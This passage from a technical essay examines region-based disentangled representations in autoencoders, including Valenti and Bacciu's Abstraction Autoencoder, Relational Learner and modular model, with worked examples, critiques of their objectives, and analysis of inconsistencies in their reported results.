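Code E uses the same six points as Code A, but with the pictures shuffled among them. It still meets the May definition, because each combination has its own region and a list of regions still gives every picture's colour and shape. But changing a factor no longer has a regular effect. Turning a red square yellow moves the code one unit left and two down, while turning a red circle yellow moves it two units left and two up.

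There are 720 ways to assign the six pictures to these points, and all of them meet the definition. A change of colour moves the code in the same way for both shapes in only 12 of them. Codes B and D also qualify if they form small clusters, even though Code D puts everything in one dimension. Any code with a well-separated cluster for each combination qualifies.

If the definition covers every factor, it excludes almost no encoders. In Shapes3D, each combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so each region would hold a single image, and any encoder that maps different images to different points would satisfy the definition. It is restrictive only when the researcher treats some factors as nuisances, because images that differ only in those factors must then share a region.

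Neuroscientists test for this loss of structure by checking whether a linear decoder trained under some conditions still works under others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied this test to neurons recorded in monkeys in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with coloured shapes much like these. In their example, a decoder learns to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. It succeeds if the four kinds of picture sit at the corners of a square, and fails if they sit at random points.

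To apply the test to the codes above, we draw the line halfway between red squares and red circles. In Code A, this line sorts all the yellow and blue pictures correctly. In Code E, it sorts the blue pictures correctly but classifies yellow squares as circles and yellow circles as squares. It gets two out of four right, which is chance. The average score over all 720 arrangements is exactly half.

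Adding dimensions makes the factors easier to read but does not help a decoder generalise from one colour to the others. If six points are placed at random in five or more dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate any group of them from the rest, so a decoder trained on all six kinds of picture would read colour and shape perfectly. The same decoder trained only on red pictures would still do no better than chance at reading shape in the others.

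Fascianelli and colleagues found this combination in a monkey's brain. They studied two monkeys that used a visual cue to decide whether to repeat their last choice or switch, and both were equally accurate. While the cue was on screen, a decoder could read the rule from one monkey's neurons, but it fell to chance on conditions left out of the decoder's training. In the other monkey, the decoder generalised to those conditions.

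A code need not be a perfect grid to generalise well. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that the corners of the square can move surprisingly far before generalisation suffers. A definition could therefore require a roughly regular arrangement of regions, which would be stricter than the May definition but looser than the block rule.

### A learned map between regions

Valenti and Bacciu restore some structure with a second network that learns to move codes between regions. The designer numbers the regions and specifies, for each relation, which region each region maps to. Suppose regions 1 to 3 hold the red, yellow and blue squares, and 4 to 6 hold the circles in the same order. The relation "next colour" sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and 4 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 to 4. Given a code and the name of a relation, the network learns to output a code in the target region.

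This works on a shuffled layout because the network can learn a different movement for each starting region. But the information that red squares and red circles share a colour comes from the designer's list. The relation can be any function on the region numbers, so a rule that turned red squares into yellow circles and blue circles into red ones would be equally valid.

A learned map still does not meet the definition of Higgins and colleagues, because it does not give colour and shape separate subspaces. It does let the code follow a change of colour, but any code that keeps the six pictures apart can do that if the matching operation may be complicated enough.

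The map also works on regions rather than exact points. Training rewards the network for reaching any probable point in the target region, and Valenti and Bacciu don't restrict the nuisance factors. A relation that moves a dSprites shape to the left may therefore also change its size or angle.

### Why real layouts are not random

The shuffling argument shows what the May definition permits, but trained autoencoders usually do better and tend to put similar images in the same part of the latent space. Valenti and Bacciu rely on this tendency, and Kalinin explains it. When the clouds of two classes overlap, the decoder sometimes confuses them, and confusing similar images adds less to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when similar classes are neighbours. When Kalinin arranged six handwritten digits along a line, the loss differed among the 360 possible orders, and the better orders kept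 similar digits together.

Among the six coloured shapes, a red square and a red circle differ only near the corners, while a red square and a blue square differ at every pixel of the object. A trained VAE would therefore probably put the two red regions side by side. This arrangement reflects pixel similarity, so it matches the factors only where they happen to agree with that similarity. Distances in the latent space are also a poor guide to how different two images are. By Kalinin's approximate formula, a tenfold increase in the squared difference between two classes can raise the preferred distance between their clusters by only about a third.

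A combination may also fail to get its own region. Kalinin found that a rare class can stay merged with a common one or form a small separate cluster at the edge of the space. If the rare class's images look like a blend of two common classes, as a rounded square looks like a blend of a circle and a square, the rare class can also end up inside the boundary between them.

### Decomposition, an earlier and broader idea

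Three years before these papers, Mathieu and colleagues proposed replacing disentanglement with what they called decomposition. It has two conditions:

- The clouds of codes for different images overlap by a suitable amount.
- The codes of the whole dataset, taken together, match a prior whose structure the researcher has chosen.

The structure might be independent dimensions, which is the special case of ordinary disentanglement. It might also be clusters, independent blocks, or a sparse pattern in which most dimensions are near zero for any one image.

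Both conditions are needed. If the clouds barely overlap, the code can become a lookup table, in which similar images may have distant codes and position has no meaning. If they overlap too much, it is hard to tell which image a code came from. Without the second condition, the codes need not follow the chosen structure.

Mathieu and colleagues gave each condition its own weight in training. They kept the β-VAE objective, in which β controls the overlap, and subtracted α · D(q(z), p(z)), where D measures how far q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, is from the prior p(z). They tested this objective on "pinwheel" data, points in a plane that form spiral arms, with a prior made of four equal Gaussian clusters. Raising α always improved the match to the prior. Raising β increased the overlap, but very large values made the match worse, because each data point's cloud is a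 single Gaussian and cannot take the shape of four clusters, however strongly training pushes it towards the prior.

Mathieu and colleagues deliberately define decomposition without reference to true factors, because real images may depend on far more causes than a code has dimensions, and a dataset may have no well-defined set of true factors. They accept that this makes the choice of structure subjective, but argue that asking for independent dimensions is subjective too. A code can therefore match a prior with six clusters without any cluster corresponding to red squares. Valenti and Bacciu use labelled images to make that connection.

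The overlap condition adds a pressure that the May definition lacks. Where clouds overlap, the model's loss is lower if similar images have nearby codes than if the codes are arranged at random. This pressure fades as the clusters separate. In Kalinin's approximation, the penalty for confusing two classes falls about 800-fold when the distance between their clusters grows from four times their spread to eight. Well-separated regions therefore make factor values easy to read, but they remove most of the pressure to place similar images near each other.

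### Factors without natural regions

A colour factor with three values or a shape factor with two divides easily into regions, but an object's size does not, because it can take any value in a range. In the May paper, Valenti and Bacciu avoided this problem by reducing the horizontal and vertical positions in dSprites from 32 values each to three (left, centre and right for the horizontal position) and treating scale and orientation as nuisance factors. The September paper leaves continuous factors to future work.

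One way to handle a continuous factor is to divide its range into intervals and give each interval its own region. Suppose objects are between 1 and 10 cm wide, and the cuts are at 4 and 7 cm. Objects 3.9 and 4.1 cm wide then fall in different regions although they look almost the same, while objects 4.1 and 6.9 cm wide fall in the same region. Narrower intervals reduce the error but require more regions. With five continuous factors and ten intervals each, a code needs 100,000 regions to cover the combinations, or 50 in total if each factor has its own block.

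Another way is to let the factor vary inside a region, so that the squares have one region and a square's size sets its position there. The region definitions do not constrain the arrangement inside a region, so size could increase from left to right among the squares and from bottom to top among the circles, which repeats the shuffling problem on a smaller scale.

Kalinin shows that training may not prevent this either. A VAE can lower its loss by storing the class along a coordinate that already holds a continuous factor. For example, it can place squares on the left half of an axis and circles on the right half, each ordered from small to large. Only size varies within each half, but the coordinate as a whole mixes shape and size. The model can also keep the classes apart while dropping a continuous factor that changes the images too little.

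Some continuous factors do have natural boundaries. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) look for them where the data suddenly become more or less common. Suppose objects just under 4 cm wide are common and objects just over 4 cm are rare, whatever their colour. The drop at 4 cm separates small objects from large ones without anyone choosing a cutoff. A smooth, reversible transformation can stretch and bend the space of factor values, but it can't remove or create such a jump. A model can therefore search for a code in which all the jumps lie along straight lines parallel to the axes.

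These lines form a grid, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, its cells match the cells of the true factors, apart from the order of the factors and the direction of each scale. This holds even when the factors are correlated, as they are when most bananas are yellow or most cows stand on grass. The cells also keep the regularity that Code E lost, since moving one cell to the right means the same change in every row. But the grid gives only the cell, so a program could learn that an object is small without learning whether it is 2 or 3 cm wide. If sizes are spread evenly over their range, there is no jump within the range to show where to divide it.

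Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned the idea into a training method called Cliff. It estimates a smoothed distribution of the codes, in which jumps appear as steep slopes, and trains the encoder to keep the slopes along one dimension at the same points whatever the values of the other dimensions. The paper's example of a suitable factor is colour, which people sense as continuous but think about in separate categories such as red and blue.

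## How is a region-based representation learned?

Cliff searches the data for boundaries that already exist. Valenti and Bacciu instead use a few labelled images to decide where the regions go. In their first model, from the May paper, the Abstraction Autoencoder (AbsAE) gathers codes into one region for each combination of factor values, and the Relational Learner (ReL) learns to move a code from one region to another. Their second model, from September, keeps both parts but gives each factor its own block.

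### Pushing codes into clusters

The AbsAE is an autoencoder with one extra penalty. Training maximises

E<sub>q(z|x)</sub>[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term from the β-VAE. The second has the form that Mathieu and colleagues used for decomposition: D measures how far the codes of the whole dataset, q(z), are from the prior p(z), and here β is its weight. The prior is a mixture:

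p(z) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(z)

Here N is the number of combinations, and p<sub>i</sub> is a Gaussian cluster with its own centre μ<sub>i</sub> and spread. The six coloured shapes need six clusters.

The β-VAE's penalty works poorly with a mixture of six clusters, because the cloud for a single image cannot take that shape. The AbsAE's encoder instead maps each image to a single point, and only the points for all images together have to fill the clusters.

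Nobody can calculate D directly, because the encoder supplies examples of codes but no formula for q(z). Valenti and Bacciu therefore borrow a method that Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Adversarial Autoencoders*. A further network, the discriminator, receives real codes mixed with points drawn at random from the prior. For each point z it estimates the probability d(z) that z is a real code. The encoder and the discriminator then train against each other:

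min<sub>φ</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> E<sub>q(z)</sub>[log d(z)] + E<sub>p(z)</sub>[log(1 − d(z))]

λ stands for the discriminator's parameters and φ for the encoder's. The discriminator raises the value by telling the two kinds of point apart, and the encoder lowers it by producing codes that look like draws from the prior.

The best possible discriminator gives d(z) = q(z)/(q(z) + p(z)). For example, where real codes are twice as common as points from the prior, d is 2/3. If the two distributions match, d is always ½ and the whole expression equals 2 ln ½, or about −1.39. If they do not overlap at all, it rises to 0. So lowering it brings the codes closer to the prior. The signs in the May paper are not quite consistent, because its overall objective adds this term to a sum that training maximises, although the encoder has to minimise the term. The minus sign in the first formula above avoids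 the problem.

*Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) notes that the method works for any prior that a program can sample, because the discriminator needs only random points from the prior. Makhzani and colleagues used a mixture of ten Gaussians as the prior for images of handwritten digits. Their autoencoder's codes matched the mixture well, while those of an ordinary VAE differed from it systematically.

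### What the labels do

Filling ten clusters does not guarantee that each cluster holds one digit. Makhzani and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator each image's label along with its code, using an extra "unknown" label for unlabelled images. After training on 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled digits, each Gaussian cluster held one digit. Handwriting style also varied in the same way within every cluster, with upright digits towards the upper left and tilted ones towards the lower right. The training did not require this regularity, and neither do the region definitions.

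In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018) fix the centre of each class before training, giving each class its own axis. During training, they penalise the squared distance between a labelled image's code and the centre of its class.

Valenti and Bacciu use labels only to place the Gaussians. They encode the labelled images, group the codes by combination of factor values, and take the mean and variance of each group. Suppose three labelled red squares have the codes (1.9, 0.1), (2.1, −0.1) and (2.0, 0.3). The Gaussian for red squares is then centred at (2.0, 0.1), with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the first dimension and 0.16 in the second. Valenti and Bacciu call the prior adaptive because the model's own codes determine it.

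Ten labelled images per combination are enough to estimate the Gaussians only if the Gaussians are simple. The latent code for Shapes3D has 16 dimensions, and ten points span at most nine directions. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which can tilt in any direction, would have no width in at least seven directions. Using one variance per dimension avoids this problem, and the September paper describes the estimate that way.

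As printed, the discriminator receives a code but no label, so it cannot detect a red square in the blue circles' region. It detects only when a region holds too many or too few codes. Images reach the right region mainly because the autoencoder tends to place similar images together, but this similarity depends on pixels rather than factors. The code for a yellow circle might therefore start nearer to the labelled yellow squares than to its own cluster. The discriminator would then push it into the wrong cluster, and the penalty would correct the mistake only if that cluster became overcrowded.

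The equal weights in the mixture can also cause errors. If half the pictures were red squares, the prior would still assign only a sixth of the codes to their region, and matching it exactly would force the surplus into other regions. In dSprites and Shapes3D every combination is equally common, so this problem doesn't arise.

*Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (2025) describes language VAEs that learn from labels for the reasoning rule behind each example, such as addition or differentiation, so that different rules separate in the latent space.

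### The training schedule

At the start of training the encoder is random, so the codes of the labelled images can't be used to decide where the regions should be. Valenti and Bacciu therefore begin with a warm-up that trains only the AbsAE, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1 in every dimension. The prior spreads the codes evenly, while the reconstruction term brings the codes of similar images together. The table shows the schedule.

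| | Handwritten formulas and dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 8 | 16 |
| Warm-up with the uniform prior | 1,000 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
| Training with the mixture prior | 5,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs |

After the warm-up, the mixture replaces the uniform prior, and codes that lie between clusters have to move into one of them. Most probably move to a nearby cluster, so the layout at the end of the warm-up strongly affects where they end up. The Relational Learner also starts training at this point, and the two parts take turns, one step each.

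### Moving a code from one region to another

The Relational Learner is the network that moves codes between regions according to the designer's list. For each relation, such as "move up", that list is a function f on the region numbers. For a relation with two inputs, training maximises

p<sub>f(i, j)</sub>(z), where z is the output of r<sub>ψ</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>)

Here z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub> are codes from regions i and j, r<sub>ψ</sub> is the network with parameters ψ, and p<sub>f(i, j)</sub> is the Gaussian of the region where the result belongs. The model's full objective adds this term, weighted by γ, to the AbsAE objective.

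Valenti and Bacciu's version of dSprites has three horizontal positions, three vertical positions and three shapes, so it needs 27 regions. Suppose region 14 holds squares in the centre of the image and region 17 holds squares at the top centre, so f(14) = 17 for "move up". One training example works like this:

1. The program draws a random point from Gaussian 14, which stands for the code of some centred square.
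2. It draws another from Gaussian 17 as an example of the right answer.
3. The network receives the first point together with a symbol for "move up", and outputs a code.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its output becomes more probable under Gaussian 17.

None of these steps needs an image, because the designer can sample as many examples as needed from the prior. To use the trained network on a real picture of a centred square, we encode the picture, apply "move up" and decode the result. The designer also has to decide what "move up" does to a shape already at the top, which could stay there or reappear at the bottom.

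Arithmetic works the same way. The Hand-Written Formulas dataset contains images of the ten digits and the signs for addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it needs 13 regions. To learn that 2 + 3 = 5, the program draws points from the regions for "2", "3" and "+" and trains the network to produce a code in the region for "5". The relation needs no separate symbol because the plus sign is itself an image with its own region. The result is an ordinary code, so the network can use it in another sum, such as 5 + 4.

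The May paper gives f(i, j) = i + j for addition, which treats the region number as the digit. If the regions run from 1 to 13 and region 1 holds the digit 0, the rule has to be i + j − 1. Regions 3 and 4 (the digits 2 and 3) then lead to region 6 (the digit 5). A larger gap is that some results, such as 7 + 5 = 12, have no region. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 45 have a sum above 9, 45 have a negative difference and 58 have a product above 9. Valenti and Bacciu do not explain what the network should output for these pairs. Training could leave them out or keep only the last digit of the result, and the choice affects how hard the task is.

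An edit can change the nuisance factors. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, so the objective favours the exact centre of the target region as the output for "move up", whatever the size or angle of the original square. A network that reached this optimum would map every centred square to the same code, and the decoder would draw the same square each time. Training may stop short of this, but an edit that keeps a square's size would need size to be a labelled factor, or an extra term that rewards keeping it.

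A smaller problem is that the printed objective uses the density instead of its logarithm. Five standard deviations from the centre, the density is about four millionths of its peak and almost flat, so a network whose outputs start that far away gets hardly any gradient to learn from. The September paper uses the logarithm, which gets steeper with distance.

### Counting regions and labels

In Valenti and Bacciu's version of Shapes3D, using one region for each combination of colour, shape and size takes 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 Gaussians, while using a separate block for each factor takes only 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. Each Gaussian needs several labelled images to fix its centre and spread, so separate blocks also require less labelling.

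With ten labelled images per region, the 120 combinations require 1,200 images. With separate blocks, 100 images can be enough if they include ten of each colour, because the same images also provide about 25 examples of each shape and 33 of each size.

The saving is even larger when people label images picked at random. On average, they would have to label about 640 images to see all 120 combinations, but only about 29 to see every colour, and by then they would almost certainly have seen every shape and size too.

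The May paper tested 10, 20 and 30 labelled samples. These must be counts per combination, because 30 images could not cover 120 regions. Valenti and Bacciu list the totals in the September paper, for versions of the datasets that treat more or fewer factors as relevant.

| Dataset version | Combinations | Labels, first model | Labels, modular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, simplest | 27 | 270 | 1,000 |
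| dSprites, middle | 135 | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| dSprites, hardest | 1,080 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| Shapes3D, simplest | 40 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Shapes3D, middle | 120 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Shapes3D, hardest | 12,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 |

The first model gets ten labels per combination in every row but the last, where it gets one. A single point cannot determine the spread of a Gaussian, so either the figure is a misprint or the first model had an impossible task in that row. Ten labels per combination would have required 120,000 labels, a quarter of the images in Shapes3D. The modular model has more labels than the first model in the simplest version of each dataset, and fewer only as the number of combinations grows.

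### One block for each factor

The encoder of the modular model outputs the eight-dimensional blocks, at most four of them, and the decoder combines them to redraw the image. Each block k has its own mixture prior, with one Gaussian for each of the factor's V<sub>k</sub> values:

p(z<sub>k</sub>) = (1/V<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>v</sub> N(μ<sub>k,v</sub>, σ²<sub>k,v</sub>)

Here N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². To find μ and σ² for yellow, the program collects all the labelled yellow images, whatever their shape, and takes the mean and variance of their colour codes. It then regroups the same images by shape to build the prior for the shape block. Training maximises

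E<sub>q(z|x)</sub>[log p(x|z)] − β Σ<sub>k</sub> KL(q(z<sub>k</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>k</sub>))

with β = 0.1. A discriminator again estimates the penalty, and the schedule is the one for dSprites, with 1,000 epochs of warm-up and 5,000 of full training.

This penalty applies to each block separately, so it allows the leak described for Code F, where red squares and red circles sit in different parts of red's region. Each block can still match its prior perfectly. A penalty on the whole code would also include the total correlation between blocks, which would penalize the leak.

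In Valenti and Bacciu's formula, the discriminator takes the whole code z. If the program samples the blocks of the prior independently, this discriminator would add the missing pressure. But that sampling treats the factors as independent, so if they are correlated, the discriminator would push some codes into the wrong regions.

Separate blocks simplify the Relational Learner's task. In Shapes3D, "next hue" has to specify a destination for each of 120 regions in the first model, but for only ten regions in the modular one. The network should move the colour block to the next colour's region and leave the other blocks as they are. The objective in the September paper, with factor i as the one that changes, is

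log p(z<sub>f(i)</sub>) · Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> log p(z<sub>j</sub>)

The first part scores the changed block against the region for its new value, and the sum scores the others. Multiplying them does not achieve the stated aim. Suppose the changed block has a log-probability of −2 and the others have a total of −3, which gives a product of 6. If the changed block drifts far from its target, and its log-probability falls to −10, the product rises to 30. Training would reward the worse result. Adding the two parts gives −5 for the good result and −13 for the bad one, which is the right order:

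log p(z<sub>f(i)</sub>) + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> log p(z<sub>j</sub>)

The multiplication is probably a misprint, since training that followed it literally would often push codes away from their targets.

In the sum, p(z<sub>j</sub>) has to be the Gaussian for the value that the original image had. If it were the whole mixture for block j, a cube that changes from red to yellow could also turn into a sphere without any penalty, because a sphere is as probable as a cube under the prior for shape. It would be simpler to copy the other blocks unchanged and let the network alter only one, which would also preserve the details within the copied blocks.

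### Rejecting unlikely codes

A known prior also lets the model decline to answer. To classify an image, the model encodes it and picks the Gaussian most likely to have produced the code. Valenti and Bacciu add a threshold α, which they vary from 0 to 0.9, and the model rejects the image if the code's probability is below α under every Gaussian. They apply the same test to the Relational Learner's output, so the model can also reject the result of an edit.

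Valenti and Bacciu do not define how to calculate this probability. The density of a Gaussian can exceed 1. With eight dimensions and a spread of 0.1 in each, it is about 64,000 at the centre. One natural way to get a probability is to divide the density under one Gaussian by the total under all of them. Suppose two regions on a line have their centres at 0 and 4, each with a spread of 1. A code at 2 gets a share of ½ from each region, so α = 0.7 rejects it. But a code at −10 gets a share of almost exactly 1 from the nearer region, although it is ten spreads away. This method therefore rejects ambiguous codes but accepts remote ones, which they hope to detect as possible attacks.

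Another conversion is the fraction of a region's codes that lie farther from the centre than the given code. This fraction falls from 1 at the centre towards 0 far away, so a threshold on it does reject remote codes. But a threshold of 0.9 would also reject 90% of codes that follow the prior exactly. The AbsAE accepted about 95% of the handwritten symbols at that threshold, so under this conversion its codes would have to lie much closer to the centres than the prior prescribes.

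Ghosh and colleagues had already given an explicit rule for a similar model. They measure the distance from a code to the centre of its region in units of the region's spread (the Mahalanobis distance), and reject the code if the distance exceeds a cut-off from the chi-square distribution. The cut-off rises from three spreads in one dimension to about 3.4 in two and 4.9 in eight, because points from a Gaussian lie farther from the centre on average as dimensions are added. In a two-dimensional region with a spread of 0.1, the rule accepts a code that is 0.2 from the centre in one direction and 0.1 in the other, but rejects one that is 0.5 away in a single direction.

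A threshold on the code alone can also miss some attacks. An attacker might change a few pixels of a red square so that its code lands in the middle of the blue circles' region, where any such threshold accepts it. Ghosh and colleagues add a second check by decoding the code and comparing the result with the input picture. The decoder would draw a blue circle, but the input still looks like a red square, so the model would reject it because the difference is large.

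## How well do the region-based models work?

In Valenti and Bacciu's own tests, their models sorted images into the right regions, moved codes between regions with few errors, and beat older models on the standard disentanglement scores. But some of these results contradict each other, and others depend on a step that would give almost any code a high score. In an independent test of the same software, with much shorter training, the codes were no easier to read than those of a β-VAE.

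### Do images land in the right region?

The Abstraction Autoencoder (AbsAE) gives each combination of factor values its own Gaussian cluster. Valenti and Bacciu tested it on a held-out fifth of each dataset, encoding each image and assigning it to the cluster most likely to have produced its code. An assignment was correct if the cluster matched the image's combination of values. They repeated the test with 10, 20 and 30 labelled images per combination and with six values of the rejection threshold α, below which the model gives no answer. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy calculated only on the images the model accepted and the accepted share in brackets.

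| Labels per combination | α | Handwritten symbols | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.917 (all) | 0.548 (all) | 0.115 (all) |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.983 (0.973) | 0.865 (0.988) | 0.699 (0.753) |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.993 (0.957) | 0.921 (0.981) | 0.854 (0.646) |
| 30 | 0 | 0.982 (all) | 0.590 (all) | 0.370 (all) |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.998 (0.982) | 0.891 (0.989) | 0.890 (0.781) |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.999 (0.951) | 0.976 (0.985) | 0.910 (0.711) |

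The handwritten symbols are the easiest case, because the only relevant factor is which of 13 symbols the image shows. An earlier symbol classifier scored 0.997 on them. Valenti and Bacciu's model, the AbsAE, scores at most 0.982 with α = 0. It beats the earlier classifier only in some rows where it leaves between 1.5% and 5% of the images unclassified, although Valenti and Bacciu write that it does so at every threshold.

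The dSprites results cannot all come from one model. With 30 labels, accuracy is 0.590 when the model accepts every image and 0.976 at α = 0.9, where it still accepts 98.5% of them. The threshold affects whether the model answers, but not which cluster it picks. At α = 0.9, the model correctly classified 0.985 × 0.976, or about 96%, of all test images. It would classify those images the same way without a threshold, so its accuracy would still be at least 96%, not 59%.

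Shapes3D has the same problem. With 10 labels, the result at α = 0.9 implies that the model gets at least 55% of all images right, but without a threshold it gets 11.5% right. Raising the threshold also cannot increase the share of images accepted, yet with 20 labels that share rises from 71.4% at α = 0.5 to 75.8% at α = 0.9.

The rows probably come from separate training runs, or else α affected training as well. In either case, the table does not show that a user can make a trained model far more accurate by having it reject a few doubtful images. The rows for α = 0 are the easiest to interpret. In those rows, the AbsAE put up to 59% of dSprites images and 37% of Shapes3D images in the right region, compared with about 4% and 1% for guessing.

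The model's accuracy on individual factors is higher than these figures, because a single wrong factor puts an image in the wrong region. If errors in the three factors were independent and equally common, 59% accuracy on the combination would mean about 84% on each factor, and 37% would mean about 72%.

### Does the Relational Learner move codes correctly?

The Relational Learner network changes a factor by moving a code to another region. To test it, Valenti and Bacciu drew a random code from the Gaussian clusters, applied a randomly chosen relation such as "move up", and checked which cluster the output belonged to. For longer chains, they fed each output back in with a new relation. The table shows the accuracy without a rejection threshold.

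| Dataset | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten symbols | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| dSprites | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Shapes3D | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.721 |

With α = 0.9, the figures for Shapes3D rise to 0.910, 0.883 and 0.863, but the model rejects 23% of the outputs after one step and 37% after ten. Valenti and Bacciu conclude that the network can apply several relations in a row without losing accuracy.

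The accuracy falls surprisingly little as the chains get longer. If each step on Shapes3D succeeded 75.2% of the time, independently of the others, and a code that went wrong stayed wrong, ten steps in a row would succeed about 6% of the time, not 72%. A later mistake can undo an earlier one, but this should be rare with 120 regions. The test may instead compare each output with the region where that step started, so that only mistakes in the last step count. Valenti and Bacciu say how they classify the final output but not how they decide which region it should be in.

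The test also uses no images. Its starting codes come from the same Gaussians that supplied the training examples, whereas a user editing a picture has to encode it first. On Shapes3D, at most 37% of images land in the right region when the model accepts everything. If the network then succeeds as often as it does on sampled codes, about 28% of edits to real pictures would end in the right region, compared with about 58% on dSprites. The decoder would still have to draw the result correctly, and Valenti and Bacciu show only selected examples of this.

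Their second paper compares relational accuracy for the first model and the modular model, which gives each factor its own block.

| Dataset version | Combinations | First model | Modular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, simplest | 27 | 0.592 | 0.724 |
| dSprites, middle | 135 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| dSprites, hardest | 1,080 | 0.491 | 0.685 |
| Shapes3D, simplest | 40 | 0.275 | 0.690 |
| Shapes3D, middle | 120 | 0.220 | 0.653 |
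| Shapes3D, hardest | 12,000 | 0.124 | 0.633 |

The figures for the first model, 0.592 and 0.220, are far below the relational accuracies in the first paper, which were 0.990 for dSprites with 27 combinations and 0.752 for Shapes3D with 120. They are exactly the first paper's clustering accuracies for these two datasets with α = 0.1, and the label counts also match, at ten per combination. Valenti and Bacciu therefore seem to have copied the wrong measure into the column for the first model.

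If the modular model's column does contain relational accuracies, the table compares two different kinds of accuracy. Comparing the same kind would then favour the first model, by 0.990 to 0.724 on dSprites and by 0.752 to 0.653 on Shapes3D. If both columns contain clustering accuracies, the comparison is sound, but it does not test moving codes between regions.

The modular model also had more labels in the simplest versions, 1,000 against 270 on dSprites and 400 on Shapes3D. In the first paper, tripling the dSprites labels from 270 to 810 raised clustering accuracy at α = 0.1 from 0.592 to 0.642, so the extra labels may explain about 0.05 of the modular model's lead of 0.13.

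In the harder versions, the first model had more labels, up to 10,800 on dSprites, and still did worse. The modular model's accuracy on Shapes3D fell only from 0.690 to 0.633 as the number of combinations rose from 40 to 12,000. If both columns measure the same thing, this is good evidence that giving each factor its own block reduces the number of labels needed.

### Why are the disentanglement scores so high?

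Valenti and Bacciu also compared their models with others on the three standard scores. Here, DCI is the average of the disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores.

| Model | dSprites: DCI | MIG | SAP | Shapes3D: DCI | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FactorVAE | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| First region model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
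| Modular region model | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

These scores assume that each factor has one dimension, so a region code should do badly on them. The evaluation avoided this by first classifying each code and replacing it with the factor values of its region. The scores therefore apply to a list such as "left, top, heart", with one entry per factor. If the classifier is accurate, this list is a strict code whatever the latent space looks like.

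The conversion raises MIG from about 0.33 to 1 for Code E, the shuffled layout for the six coloured shapes. Before the conversion, MIG is low because the first coordinate carries only 0.92 of the 1.58 bits about colour, and the second carries only 0.08 of the 1 bit about shape. Afterwards, MIG is 1 because a list of regions gives every picture's colour and shape. Code B, with both factors mixed in both dimensions, would rise from 0 to 1. These high scores measure how well the classifier works, not how the code arranges the factors.

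Valenti and Bacciu scored the raw codes of the β-VAE and FactorVAE, without converting them in the same way. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on those codes with the same labels and score its predictions. Mahon and colleagues found that a small neural network could predict the factors of Shapes3D from a β-VAE's code with 99.8% accuracy. That network was trained on far more labelled images, but the result suggests that a β-VAE would also score well after conversion.

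The MIG of 0.994 on dSprites is hard to reconcile with the clustering results. In this version of the dataset, each of the three relevant factors has three values. If the AbsAE classified images at its best accuracy of 97.6% and its mistakes were spread evenly over the factors, the converted code would have a MIG of about 0.95. To reach 0.994, the classifier would need to get each factor right about 99.9% of the time.

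The newer model also does not always score higher. Valenti and Bacciu write that modular representations improve every score, but MIG on dSprites fell from 0.994 to 0.972. On Shapes3D, a model by Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen that learns from partial labels scored a perfect 1.0 on both DCI and SAP, well ahead of either region model, although its MIG was only 0.3.

One result in the first paper does not depend on the conversion. As β rises, the β-VAE reconstructs images less accurately, while the AbsAE's error hardly changes. This is plausible because the AbsAE adds no noise to its codes and penalises them only as a whole. But β multiplies a different penalty in each model, so the same β need not constrain both models equally.

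### Single-neuron classification and neuron knockout

Mahon and colleagues tested the region approach independently, using the public code and calling the model WeakDE. They compared it with the β-VAE and several other models on two measures of strict disentanglement, where "neuron" means a latent dimension.

Single-neuron classification (SNC) measures how well one dimension alone predicts a factor. The researcher first assigns each factor a dimension, choosing the assignment with the most mutual information in total and never using a dimension twice. The program then divides that dimension into intervals, one per factor value, and predicts the value from the interval. If a is the accuracy and r the accuracy expected by chance, the score is

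SNC = max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r))

Neuron knockout (NK), the removal test mentioned under fault tolerance, is the drop in accuracy when a small neural network learns to predict the factor without the assigned dimension. A high NK means the information about the factor was only in that dimension.

In Code A, which is strict, SNC and NK are both 1 for both factors. Code C stores colour in two dimensions, "red or not" and "blue or not". Either one alone identifies the colour two thirds of the time, which becomes 0.5 after the correction for chance, so SNC for colour is 0.5. Removing one dimension lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so NK for colour is also 0.5.

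The table gives averages over all factors, in percent.

| Dataset | Model | One dimension (SNC) | Whole code, linear classifier | Whole code, small network | Drop after knockout (NK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
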